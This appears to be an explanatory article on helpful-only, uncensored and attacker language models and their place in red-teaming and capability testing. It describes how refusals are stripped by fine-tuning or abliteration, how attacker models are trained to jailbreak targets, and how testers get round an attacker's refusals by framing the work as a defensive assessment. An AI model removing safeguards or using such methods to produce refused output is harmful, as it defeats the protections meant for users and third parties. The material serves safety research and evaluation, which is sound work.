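# Helpful-Only and Uncensored Models: Their Use in Red-Teaming and the Risks of Releasing Them

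## What helpful-only, uncensored and attacker models are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies build chatbots on such models and train them to decline some requests, such as instructions for a bomb or a threat to send to a former partner. A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. AI companies mostly keep these models in-house and use them for red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system as an adversary would to find and fix its weaknesses. An uncensored model behaves in much the same way but is public. Someone has either removed the refusals from a model that anyone can download or trained a model that never had them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models, excluding repackaged copies, on the model-sharing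 website Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. An attacker model is one that people use to write attacks on another AI system.

The terms overlap in practice, but they are easiest to distinguish by looking at what can stop an ordinary chatbot from answering a request.

### The layers of safeguards

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model has learned about a great many things, including phishing emails, but it has no fixed role. If given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions because the text looks like a list.

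The developer then turns the base model into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers chatted with an early assistant and saw two candidate replies at every turn. In one task they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In another they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers used these to train a scoring model that favoured helpful and less harmful replies, then adjusted the assistant towards replies that scored well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant learns to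 refuse from the harmfulness data, so the same procedure without those data produces a helpful-only model.

A scoring model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging which of two replies was less harmful. It tended to score the more harmful one higher, because obeying a bad request is a way of being helpful.

Showing a model examples of good behaviour in its prompt, instead of training it to behave well, did little to protect the models of 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to draw harmful output from several kinds of model. Models prompted with fourteen sample conversations demonstrating helpful and harmless conduct were not significantly harder to attack than models prompted with one sample conversation that only set up the chat format. Among models trained with reinforcement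 learning, however, larger ones were harder to attack.

The last layer is a safety classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's system card, or safety document, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) presents the two as configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and a much narrower release. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), classifiers check each prompt to Fable 5, and flagged prompts are either refused or answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

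Mythos is still not a helpful-only model. Anthropic's card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The card also lists a separate helpful-only version in a test of influence campaigns. The same underlying model can therefore exist with refusal training and classifiers, with refusal training alone, or with neither.

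Classifiers of this kind run on the company's own servers. An open-weight model, which its developer publishes as a file that anyone can download, run and change, lacks this protection unless the person running it adds it. The developer also cannot recall the file. Anyone who wants to remove such a model's safeguards only has to remove its refusal training. 10a Labs therefore defines uncensoring as work on the refusals in the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), not on outside filters.

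### One request, six replies

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email that poses as the recipient's bank and gets them to type in a password. The request is plainly harmful.

| Model | Missing layer | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | None | Declines, perhaps with advice on spotting such emails |
| Helpful-only model | Refusal training, and the classifier | Writes the email |
| Uncensored model | Refusal training, and the classifier | Writes the email, often on the user's own computer |
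| Abliterated model | The classifier; the refusal training is there but disabled | Writes the email |
| Ordinary assistant under a jailbreak | None | Declines the plain request, but may write the email when a prompt disguises it |
| Base model | Everything after pretraining | Hard to predict: an email, a stray continuation of the text, or a refusal |

Helpful-only and uncensored models give the same reply, but they differ in who changed the model and who holds the result. The two categories can overlap. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) removed the refusals from several companies' published models and released the results for safety research under the name "helpful-only". The Jinx models serve the purpose of helpful-only models but have the origin of uncensored ones, and because anyone can download them, their origin is what matters for the risks. The changes removed nearly all refusals. Alibaba's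 Qwen3-32B, for example, refused 89% of the harmful requests in a set of 100, while the Jinx version refused none.

Helpful-only and uncensored models are not built to do harm. If a user asks for a cake recipe, they should give one. Bai and colleagues point out that a developer could "flip the sign" of harmlessness training and reward harmful replies, which would produce a model that tends to do harm even when the user hasn't asked for it. By contrast, a helpful-only model is supposed to leave the choice of ends to the user. Removing refusals can, however, have considerable side effects on a model's other behavior.

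A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an ordinary model into giving an answer it would normally refuse. The model itself doesn't change, so it still refuses the next user who asks directly. The developer can also study the jailbreak and train the model against it, and a classifier may still catch the output. An uncensored model consistently answers without a jailbreak, and the developer has no control over it.

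Refusal comes only partly from chat training, since base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both refused about 3% of harmless instructions. The count included only refusals with stock openings such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some, and the researchers warn that small changes to a prompt can change a base model's refusal rate considerably.

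Models trained only to predict text may well refuse requests partly because recent pretraining data contain the output of older chatbots, or text that developers have filtered or written to encourage refusals. But Meta's first LLaMA, one of the three models, learned from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests, often with a blunt refusal or a claim not to understand. In a later test, Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and all of them when the prompt introduced a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant, though many of those refusals were again claims of incompetence. Some of the tendency to refuse seems to come from the character the prompt sets up, since polite assistants in ordinary writing do sometimes say no.

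### How refusals disappear

There are three ways for a model to end up without refusals, and they differ in what is left behind.

Developers can leave refusals out of a model's training data. The first helpful-only models learned from helpfulness data alone, and early uncensored models were built on a similar idea. Eric Hartford, who made several uncensored models, explains in *Uncensored Models* that the public chat models of the time had inherited their refusals by accident. Their developers had trained them on questions and answers collected from ChatGPT, including refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and how to word it. Removing the refusals from the data and repeating the same training produced a far more compliant model.

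Leaving out refusal training may no longer be enough to make a model helpful-only, because base models now tend to refuse some requests even without it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained base models only on harmless mathematics transcripts. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful ones.

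Further training can also remove an assistant's refusals. Someone takes a finished assistant and trains it on examples that comply with harmful requests. The model already had the knowledge, and the extra training changes which requests it will answer. Zhao and Dong, who call their own recipe relatively simple, write that safety training is hard to build and that "breaking it down is remarkably easy".

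The remaining route involves no retraining. As a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to features of the text. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such pattern, called a "direction", that corresponds to refusing. Suppressing it stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. An abliterated model is an uncensored model in which someone has made that suppression permanent.

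Kissane and colleagues found that the same method worked on two of their three base models, which suggests that chat training had strengthened a mechanism already in place. It failed on LLaMA's base model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves several distinct directions rather than one, and the review of this research in *Minionese* (2026) describes families of them. The review also covers evidence that recognising a request as harmful and refusing it are separable inside a model. A jailbreak can stop the refusal without removing the internal signal for "harmful", so a model that complies may still be able to tell good requests from bad.

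### Attacker models

An assistant that answers harmful questions causes harm when a user acts on its answers, for example by sending a phishing email it wrote. The usual measure of this danger is uplift, which is how much further the model gets someone towards a harmful goal than other available sources would.

An attacker model writes prompts meant to make another AI system, the target model, produce forbidden output. For example, it might write a prompt that gets a well-guarded commercial chatbot to write a phishing email, even if it could not write a good one itself. It is judged by its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed.

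*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attacker model built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The attacker wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. With no special training, the attacker produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, giving the developers 18,444 failures to examine. When the researchers rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but the questions became less varied. The word "invisible" now appeared in 78% of them, because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well.

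The attacker in this experiment was a base model prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone. In the simplest setting, only 2.3% of its questions were offensive in themselves, and the experiment did not need an uncensored model. "Attacker" therefore describes a role that several kinds of model can fill. Ordinary assistants are often poorly suited to this role because many useful attacks look like requests they have learned to decline.

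Uncensored assistants and attacker models pose different risks. An uncensored assistant can help its user only as far as its own abilities allow, so a weak one is a limited danger. An attacker model can be weaker than its target and still get past its safeguards; Perez and colleagues found that smaller attackers were effective too. Attacker models therefore threaten even the strongest systems, but that threat shrinks as safeguards improve, whereas better safeguards on commercial chatbots don't reduce the danger from an uncensored assistant already running on someone's laptop.

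### Where the models came from

The vocabulary comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and noted that helpfulness to the user would conflict with harmlessness to others when someone wanted help with a harmful activity. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues studied this conflict by training some models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and others on helpfulness data alone. They called the second group helpful-only and found them "far easier to red-team".

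In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, used a helpful-only model to train a harmless assistant. The helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them, and the researchers then trained a model on the rewritten versions. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends a fictional app, and the final one advises against the idea. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, also propose using such models as a neutral starting point for organisations with their own safety rules, because a model with fixed refusals adapts badly to new rules.

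Public uncensored models appeared in 2023, when open-weight models were good enough to be worth altering. Hartford's were among the first, and he credits others' earlier work on a model called Vicuna.

People disagree about who should have models that do not refuse. Some would limit them to the companies that build them and to outside testers whose identity and purpose have been checked. Others would publish them, so that independent researchers and ordinary users need no company's permission. Still others focus on the uncensored models already in circulation, and on how to limit their spread and make refusals harder to remove. Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway with the tools already available.

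## Why red-teaming needs models that do not refuse

Red-teamers use models that do not refuse for four jobs: writing attacks on other models, measuring the worst a model could do, producing harmful examples to train safety classifiers, and providing a baseline for judging a safety-trained model. Refusals interfere with all four, but not equally. Attack writing is the job for which researchers have counted refusals, and also the one ordinary models come closest to doing well enough. Ordinary models are much less suitable for finding out what a model is capable of.

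### Writing attacks

An assistant that won't draft a phishing email may also decline to write a prompt that tricks another chatbot into drafting one, which leaves the tester without a prompt to test that chatbot with.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a system in which one model attacks another over up to ten rounds of conversation. It reports that in preliminary trials GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The figure comes without a count of requests and covers one old model under one set of instructions, so it is best read as "most of the time". Owiredu-Ashley then dropped GPT-4 and trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on roughly 10,700 attack examples.

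Even this purpose-built attacker refused three times in the main experiment, which had 15 conversations, one for each pairing of five harmful goals with three target models. All three refusals came in conversations with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's own refusals earlier in the conversation may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. The attacker sends no attack in a round it refuses, which makes the target look more robust than it is. Owiredu-Ashley puts the loss at 3 of Gemini's 10 possible turns, but the paper's averages imply about 41 rounds against Gemini, so the distortion was probably small.

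Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, counted refusals more carefully. They trained a single model to act as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote a request into a trickier version, and the defender answered the rewritten request. A separate model judged each exchange and supplied the rewards. Half of the starting requests were harmless, so that the defender could not win by refusing everything. They then sampled thousands of attack attempts from each of five models partway through this training and had another model count the refusals.

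| Attacker | Attempts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,527 | 1,144 | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, abliterated | 4,705 | 339 | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 3,121 | 3 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4,691 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,698 | 5 | 0.11% |

The same weights were learning to attack and to refuse at once, so these rates don't describe the models as their developers released them. Liu and colleagues think the safety training carried over into the attacker's role. They also credit their method for the abliterated model's lower rate, which seems partly backwards, because the training probably put refusals back. That model gave safe replies to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark before the training and to 84.6% afterwards. Refusals were also erratic. One trained copy of Llama declined even to rephrase a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge,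 while another copy, trained with the same random seed, refused nothing at the same step.

The gap between the two families is still too large to dismiss. Before the game began, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 88% of the toxic prompts in that benchmark and Llama to 86%, so the two models were about equally strict with harmful questions. They differed in whether they treated writing an attack as harmful.

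Researchers who need an attacker model depend on which models happen to cooperate. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues found in *ATTCK-R* (October 2026) that most safety-trained models refused to act as attackers, which left them with Alibaba's Qwen-3. They write that reproducible red-teaming depends on "the incidental availability of a compliant model". Some testers get round refusals by presenting the work to the attacker model as a defensive security assessment, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. This can work, but the result then depends partly on how well the tester persuaded the model.

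### What refused attacks do to the score

Refusals can badly distort a red-teaming result. Suppose a tester asks an attacker model for 1,000 attacks on a chatbot. The model refuses 850 of the requests and writes 150 attacks, of which 30 succeed.

If an attacker model is asked for 1,000 attacks, sends 150, and 30 succeed, the success rate is 3% of the attacks requested or 20% of the attacks sent. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which one it is. The 3% looks reassuring, but it is low mostly because the attacker model refused most of the requests.

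The 20% is also unreliable, because the 150 attacks are not a random sample. The attacker is most likely to refuse the requests that look worst, so the missing attacks may include the most dangerous ones. If all 850 missing attacks had failed, the true success rate would be 3%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 88%. The test results can't narrow that range without some assumption about the unwritten attacks. If 40% of them would have worked, for example, the true rate would be 37%, well above both the 3% and the 20% that the tester might publish.

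The number of successful attacks also depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same model outputs to eight automated judges used in published red-teaming studies. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% from a human annotator on the two models tested. A careful report would give the number of attacks requested, refused and sent, and name the judge.

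### Do ordinary models suffice as attackers?

If Qwen2.5 almost never refuses to write an attack, a tester can use it without first removing its refusals. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested something close to this by setting a range of attackers against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in conversations of up to five turns. Judging by the gains the paper reports, the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on about 60% of harmful goals across two standard test sets. A version of the same model with its refusals trained away succeeded on 52.5% and 55%. Uncensoring a model that rarely refuses this kind of work did not help and may have slightly lowered its success rate.

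Other uncensored models did much worse, so a model that will write attacks is evidently not always good at writing them. An abliterated Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters succeeded between 11% and 14% of the time. An uncensored GPT-4o succeeded about 12% of the time, but reached 36% to 46% when it followed a published multi-turn attack strategy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues improved attackers by training them with reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote a prompt, GPT-4.1 replied, and a judge model rewarded the attacker when the prompt kept to the harmful goal and the reply served it. After training, Qwen2.5-14B's attacks succeeded 90% of the time on one test set and 91% on the other. They also worked 82% to 93% of the time on three models the attacker had not trained against, though all three were small.

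The researchers conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient" for a good attacker. Their results support "insufficient", but whether it is necessary depends on the model. Qwen2.5 needed no uncensoring. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family that reasons before it answers, started with a success rate at or near zero, because models of this kind often notice that the task is adversarial and censor themselves. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from a single message to between 71% and 79%, removing the reluctance without a separate uncensoring step. Testers therefore can't assume that the next release of a compliant model will also be compliant.

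In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) chose the safety-trained Qwen3-8B to show that an effective attacker need not begin as an uncensored model. They wanted a general-purpose attacker that takes a goal described in plain language, such as getting a chatbot to write malware, and devises attacks for it. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme, and they trained the attacker on these. On the goals used in training, the attacker's success rate was 85%, compared with 33.89% for the same model without the training.

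On goals that the attacker had not trained on, the rate was 29.35% against 20.87%, a much smaller gain. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the training goals and fixed software checks judged the new ones. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had rewritten the goal into something the checks didn't look for. The targets were also small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The study supports the claim that a safety-trained model can become an attacker, but it is weaker evidence of how well such an attacker would do against the strongest current chatbots.

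I don't think these results show that red-teaming can do without models that don't refuse. The attackers started out as ordinary models, but after training they no longer behaved like ordinary models when asked for an attack. Testers can therefore train an ordinary model instead of downloading an uncensored one.

Starting from an ordinary open model also limits how strong the attacker can be. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker's ability relative to its target predicts success. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four published attack methods. They scored each pair by the share of 50 harmful requests on which the best method succeeded within 25 tries, and measured general ability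 with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

More able attackers did better, almost in a straight line, and success fell sharply once the target was more able than the attacker. The researchers express the gap between the two in log-odds, where a score of p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). Their typical fit is:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

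If an attacker scores 60% on the exam, the formula predicts that it will succeed on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, about 31% against one that scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%. Four early Llama models were far harder to break than the formula predicts, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse.

All the leading commercial models in the study were more capable than every attacker model. A developer can close that gap by using a helpful-only version of its newest model to attack the ordinary version. Outside testers have to use weaker attackers, and may then conclude that a model is well defended when their attack was too weak to tell.

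Panfilov and colleagues noted that specially trained attackers are the exception, and the Microsoft results support this. A trained Qwen2.5 with only 7 billion parameters succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of one test set and 84.5% of the other, so training can make up for much of an attacker's lack of ability. It is unclear how far this carries over to newer targets. Owiredu-Ashley's trained attacker succeeded in only 4 of 15 conversations with models from late 2025 and early 2026, but the sample was tiny and the training was of a different kind.

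### Measuring what a model could do at worst

An attack needs only a cleverly worded prompt, but a capability test has to show whether the model can produce the dangerous answer. A refusal doesn't show this, because a model that declines to plan a cyberattack scores zero, the same as a model that doesn't know how to plan one.

A jailbreak or further training can defeat a model's refusals, so a developer deciding how much protection the model needs has to know what it can do without them.

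Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to put a number on this. Kaur compares a model that poses an elevated risk with one that poses an acceptable risk, but the arithmetic works equally well for a model that has a dangerous ability and one that lacks it. Let q₁ be the chance that a single trial produces the harmful result if the model has the ability, and q₀ the chance if it lacks it. The evidence in one clean trial, measured in bits, is then:

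κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence halves the odds that the model has the ability. If a capable model refuses every time, q₁ and q₀ are both zero, the fraction is 1, and κ is zero, so even a thousand refusals provide no evidence about whether the model has the ability.

Partial refusal is nearly as bad as total refusal. Suppose, again for illustration, that a capable model solves half of the test questions when it tries, and an incapable one solves none. Each failure by a helpful-only version then gives one bit of evidence that the model is incapable. If the ordinary version refuses 98% of the questions, a capable model solves only 1% overall. Each failure then gives about 0.0145 bits, so it takes about 69 failures to match one by the helpful-only version. That figure assumes the trials are independent, so it is too low if questions are repeated, because a model that refuses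 a question once will usually refuse it again.

The same formula shows why a willing model isn't enough. A helpful-only model that lacks the ability may still write something confident and wrong. If the judge accepts it, q₀ rises along with q₁ and the test becomes worse at telling the two cases apart. In one of Kaur's examples, a test with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1 yields 3.17 bits per trial, while five trials with q₀ at 0.85 yield only 2.92 bits in total. Testers of helpful-only models therefore have to check whether an answer would work. Several of the judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison lean towards measuring compliance, which is of little use for a model that always complies.

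Uplift studies, which use human participants, have the same problem. Typically, one group attempts a task with the internet alone and another with the internet and the model, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. If the model refuses to help, both groups are effectively using only the internet, so the measured uplift is close to zero regardless of the model's capabilities. The test is more informative with a helpful-only version of the model, like the one Anthropic used in its influence-campaign test for Mythos 5.1.

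A tester could instead jailbreak the ordinary model and measure its responses. The result would then depend on the tester's skill as well as the model's ability, and a low score could mean that the jailbreak was poor. This method is useful for showing the minimum a model can do, but it can't establish the upper limit, which a developer needs before declaring the model safe to release.

### Producing examples for safety classifiers

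A safety classifier that screens a chatbot's answers learns from labelled examples, which must include many harmful answers. Ordinary chatbots mostly decline to write these. People can write them by hand, but the work is slow and can harm the writers. A helpful-only model can generate thousands on any chosen subject. Anthropic's Constitutional AI relied on harmful answers from a helpful-only model in 2022.

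The classifier also needs harmless text on the same subjects, or it may learn the subject instead of the harm. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from one Llama model that the human annotator had passed. A simple search for refusal phrases identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier also missed many replies to requests for misinformation, a category it doesn't have. To teach a classifier the difference between harmful and harmless answers, a developer can generate pairs of them by running helpful-only and ordinary versions of a model on similar requests.

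The closest measured evidence comes from training a model itself to refuse, rather than training a separate classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, in alternation with an attacker. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the share that drew harmful output fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The stronger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender's compliance with harmless requests that looked harmful fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

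Generating many attacks does not guarantee that they will be varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story. When the attacker and defender learned together, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also came to produce a narrower range of attacks, which may be why their defenders remained fairly weak against an older family of jailbreaks.

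Developers can get some harmful examples without a helpful-only model by attacking the ordinary model and saving the responses where it fails to refuse, as DeepMind did in 2022. But that method collects only responses that existing attacks can produce, so a classifier trained on them would have few examples of what a new attack might elicit.

### Serving as a baseline

A safety-trained model's low harm rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have learned to refuse well or may be too weak to cause harm. Red-teamers can tell which is true by comparing it with a version that does not refuse.

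Liu and colleagues report how often Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced harmful output before and after abliteration. On plainly worded harmful requests from a standard test set, the rate was 16.3% for the ordinary model and 74.7% for the abliterated version, a difference of 58 percentage points. On requests disguised as jailbreaks, the rates were 67.5% and 99.1%, a difference of 32 points. Refusal training therefore gave more protection against plainly worded requests than against disguised ones. With only the ordinary model's scores, a red team could see that disguised requests succeed more often, but not how much protection refusal training still gave against them.

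The comparison also shows that safety training makes a model refuse some harmless requests. The ordinary Llama complied with 92.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the abliterated one with 98.8%. But the abliterated version did worse on a test of general helpfulness, where it won 19.7% of comparisons with a stronger model and the ordinary version won 24.7%. Abliteration evidently changed more than the refusals, so an abliterated model is only an approximate baseline.

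Testers can use the same logic to measure the outer layers of protection. Rahman and colleagues ran an established multi-turn attack on models with and without a protective instruction in the prompt. The attack's average success rate was 89.6% without the instruction and 60.8% with it, so the instruction lowered it by 28.8 percentage points.

Base models make poor baselines for measuring safety training because they often refuse harmful requests too. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, on 200 direct harmful requests, the base model refusal rates were 29.5% for Mistral's Ministral, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 97.5% for a Qwen model. Later safety training could raise the Qwen model's rate by at most 2.5 points, so it would look almost useless in a comparison with the base model. To measure the full effect of safety measures, including any applied during pretraining,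 a developer needs a version of the model that complies with harmful requests.

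## The case for keeping them with labs and vetted testers

Red-teamers need models that do not refuse. The companies that build the strongest models share such versions with only a limited number of outsiders: government testers, research fellows, and security professionals who have verified their identity and work. Their first argument is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

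### The argument

Even a developer that measures a helpful-only model's abilities as well as it can may miss something. If the model runs only on its own servers, the developer can add a classifier, shorten the list of users or switch the model off the day it finds out. It can do none of this for copies on thousands of private hard drives. Sharing too little loses some months of useful work, which the developer can make up for later by widening access, but it can't undo sharing too much. This difference should count for more when the developer is less certain of what the model can do.

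Restricting a helpful-only model to labs and vetted testers achieves little if a public uncensored model can already do the same things. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the most capable models, and the companies' own programmes follow that pattern.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that companies do use their power to withdraw access. It gave individuals who already had access to its less restricted models until October 1 to register a physical security key or lose that access. After finding a technical fault in its identity checks, it removed some approved accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no promise of approval. It will also withdraw an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API in February 2027.

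Companies can also watch what approved users do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the rules for its vetted access to less restricted models, requires participants to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations with an existing exemption may use the models without retention. Logging can't stop a determined user from copying out a harmful answer, but the company may notice a pattern and close the account. The developer has no such record when someone runs an uncensored model at home.

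The remaining argument is that a fairly small number of skilled people can deliver most of the defensive benefit. The best evidence is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the project began in April with about 50 organisations and then added around 150 more, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (Reuters, 2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

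The partners found a lot of flaws for such a small group, but this does not show how many more a wider release would have uncovered, or how many flaws attackers would have found first. Anthropic also picked organisations responsible for critical software, where a capable model had plenty to find, so the partners were not a random sample.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it lacked the means to release such a model safely. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says general release would need very robust protections against misuse, which "we (and, to our knowledge, all other AI developers) have yet to develop". Precise protections are difficult because the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone breaking into it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) puts more weight on getting the models to many defenders before attackers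 have equivalents, but still warns of "risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means a model pursuing ends its user did not intend. OpenAI wrote this after an incident in which its own models had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

### Helpful-only versions inside the companies

Anthropic has made helpful-only versions across several generations of Claude. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports tests on three of them, built from Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The paper suggests that a company could use such models not only to measure dangerous abilities but also to help train new models with different values, work that an ordinary model might resist.

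OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds in the field under test. The company may have to train a separate variant for this. Google was more cautious with outside testers of the first Gemini models, according to its 2023 report. External groups tested versions that still had their refusal training, though some groups could turn down the filters around the model.

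Outside researchers sometimes get access to helpful-only models through fellowships. The study of the three Claude versions came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The fellows had access that the public does not. They could question the models at length, and they trained compliant versions of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model whose weights are not public.

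Even so, the fellows could not work out why the three helpful-only Claude models behaved quite differently from one another, because Anthropic has not published how it trained them. Testers without this information can report odd behavior but have to guess at its cause.

### Government testers

Under agreements with AI companies, two government bodies test models before public release: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies attacked several early versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", safety classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release.

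Anthropic has also given these testers versions of its models with different levels of safeguards, from fully protected to unprotected and helpful-only. Testers need the protected versions to find out whether a classifier can be beaten, and the unprotected ones to judge how serious a leak is by comparing it with what the model would have written without safeguards. For example, a jailbreak that extracts a vague, partial answer matters less if the unprotected model gives a complete one.

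Long tasks strengthen the case for reduced safeguards, because one refusal can end the whole run. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports an AISI test in which models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos in 3 of 10, a difference too small to rank them. As an illustration, if a fully capable model refused each step with a 2% probability, independently of the others, and one refusal ended the run, its chance of finishing all 32 steps would be 0.98³², or about 52%. At a 5% refusal rate, it would be 19%. In practice a tester can retry a refused step, which reduces the effect somewhat.

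### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Far more people get less restricted models through vetted commercial programmes than through government testing or fellowships. These programmes are for computer security, where "red teaming" has its older meaning of attacking an organisation's systems with its permission, also called penetration testing. Their models refuse fewer requests in that field but keep their other refusals, so they are not helpful-only.

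In April 2026 OpenAI offered a permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a first group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. The next month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. To illustrate them, OpenAI described a user who asks first for code to break in through a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and then for an attack on a live server.

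| Level | Who could use it | What OpenAI's examples show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | Anyone | Blocks the request for an exploit, or offers a harmless substitute such as a tool that checks for affected versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declines to attack a live server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group defending critical infrastructure | Builds the live attack and tries it on a test service, which it breaks into |

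The middle level was for most security work, such as analysing malware, ranking reported flaws by urgency and checking that fixes work. OpenAI recommended it to most teams and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for those that still got refusals during authorised work, mainly penetration testers.

Applicants had to be vetted and approved. From June 1, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on systems resisted phishing. Approved accounts are an obvious target for theft because a thief could use one without passing the identity check. OpenAI added stronger verification, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses at the top level.

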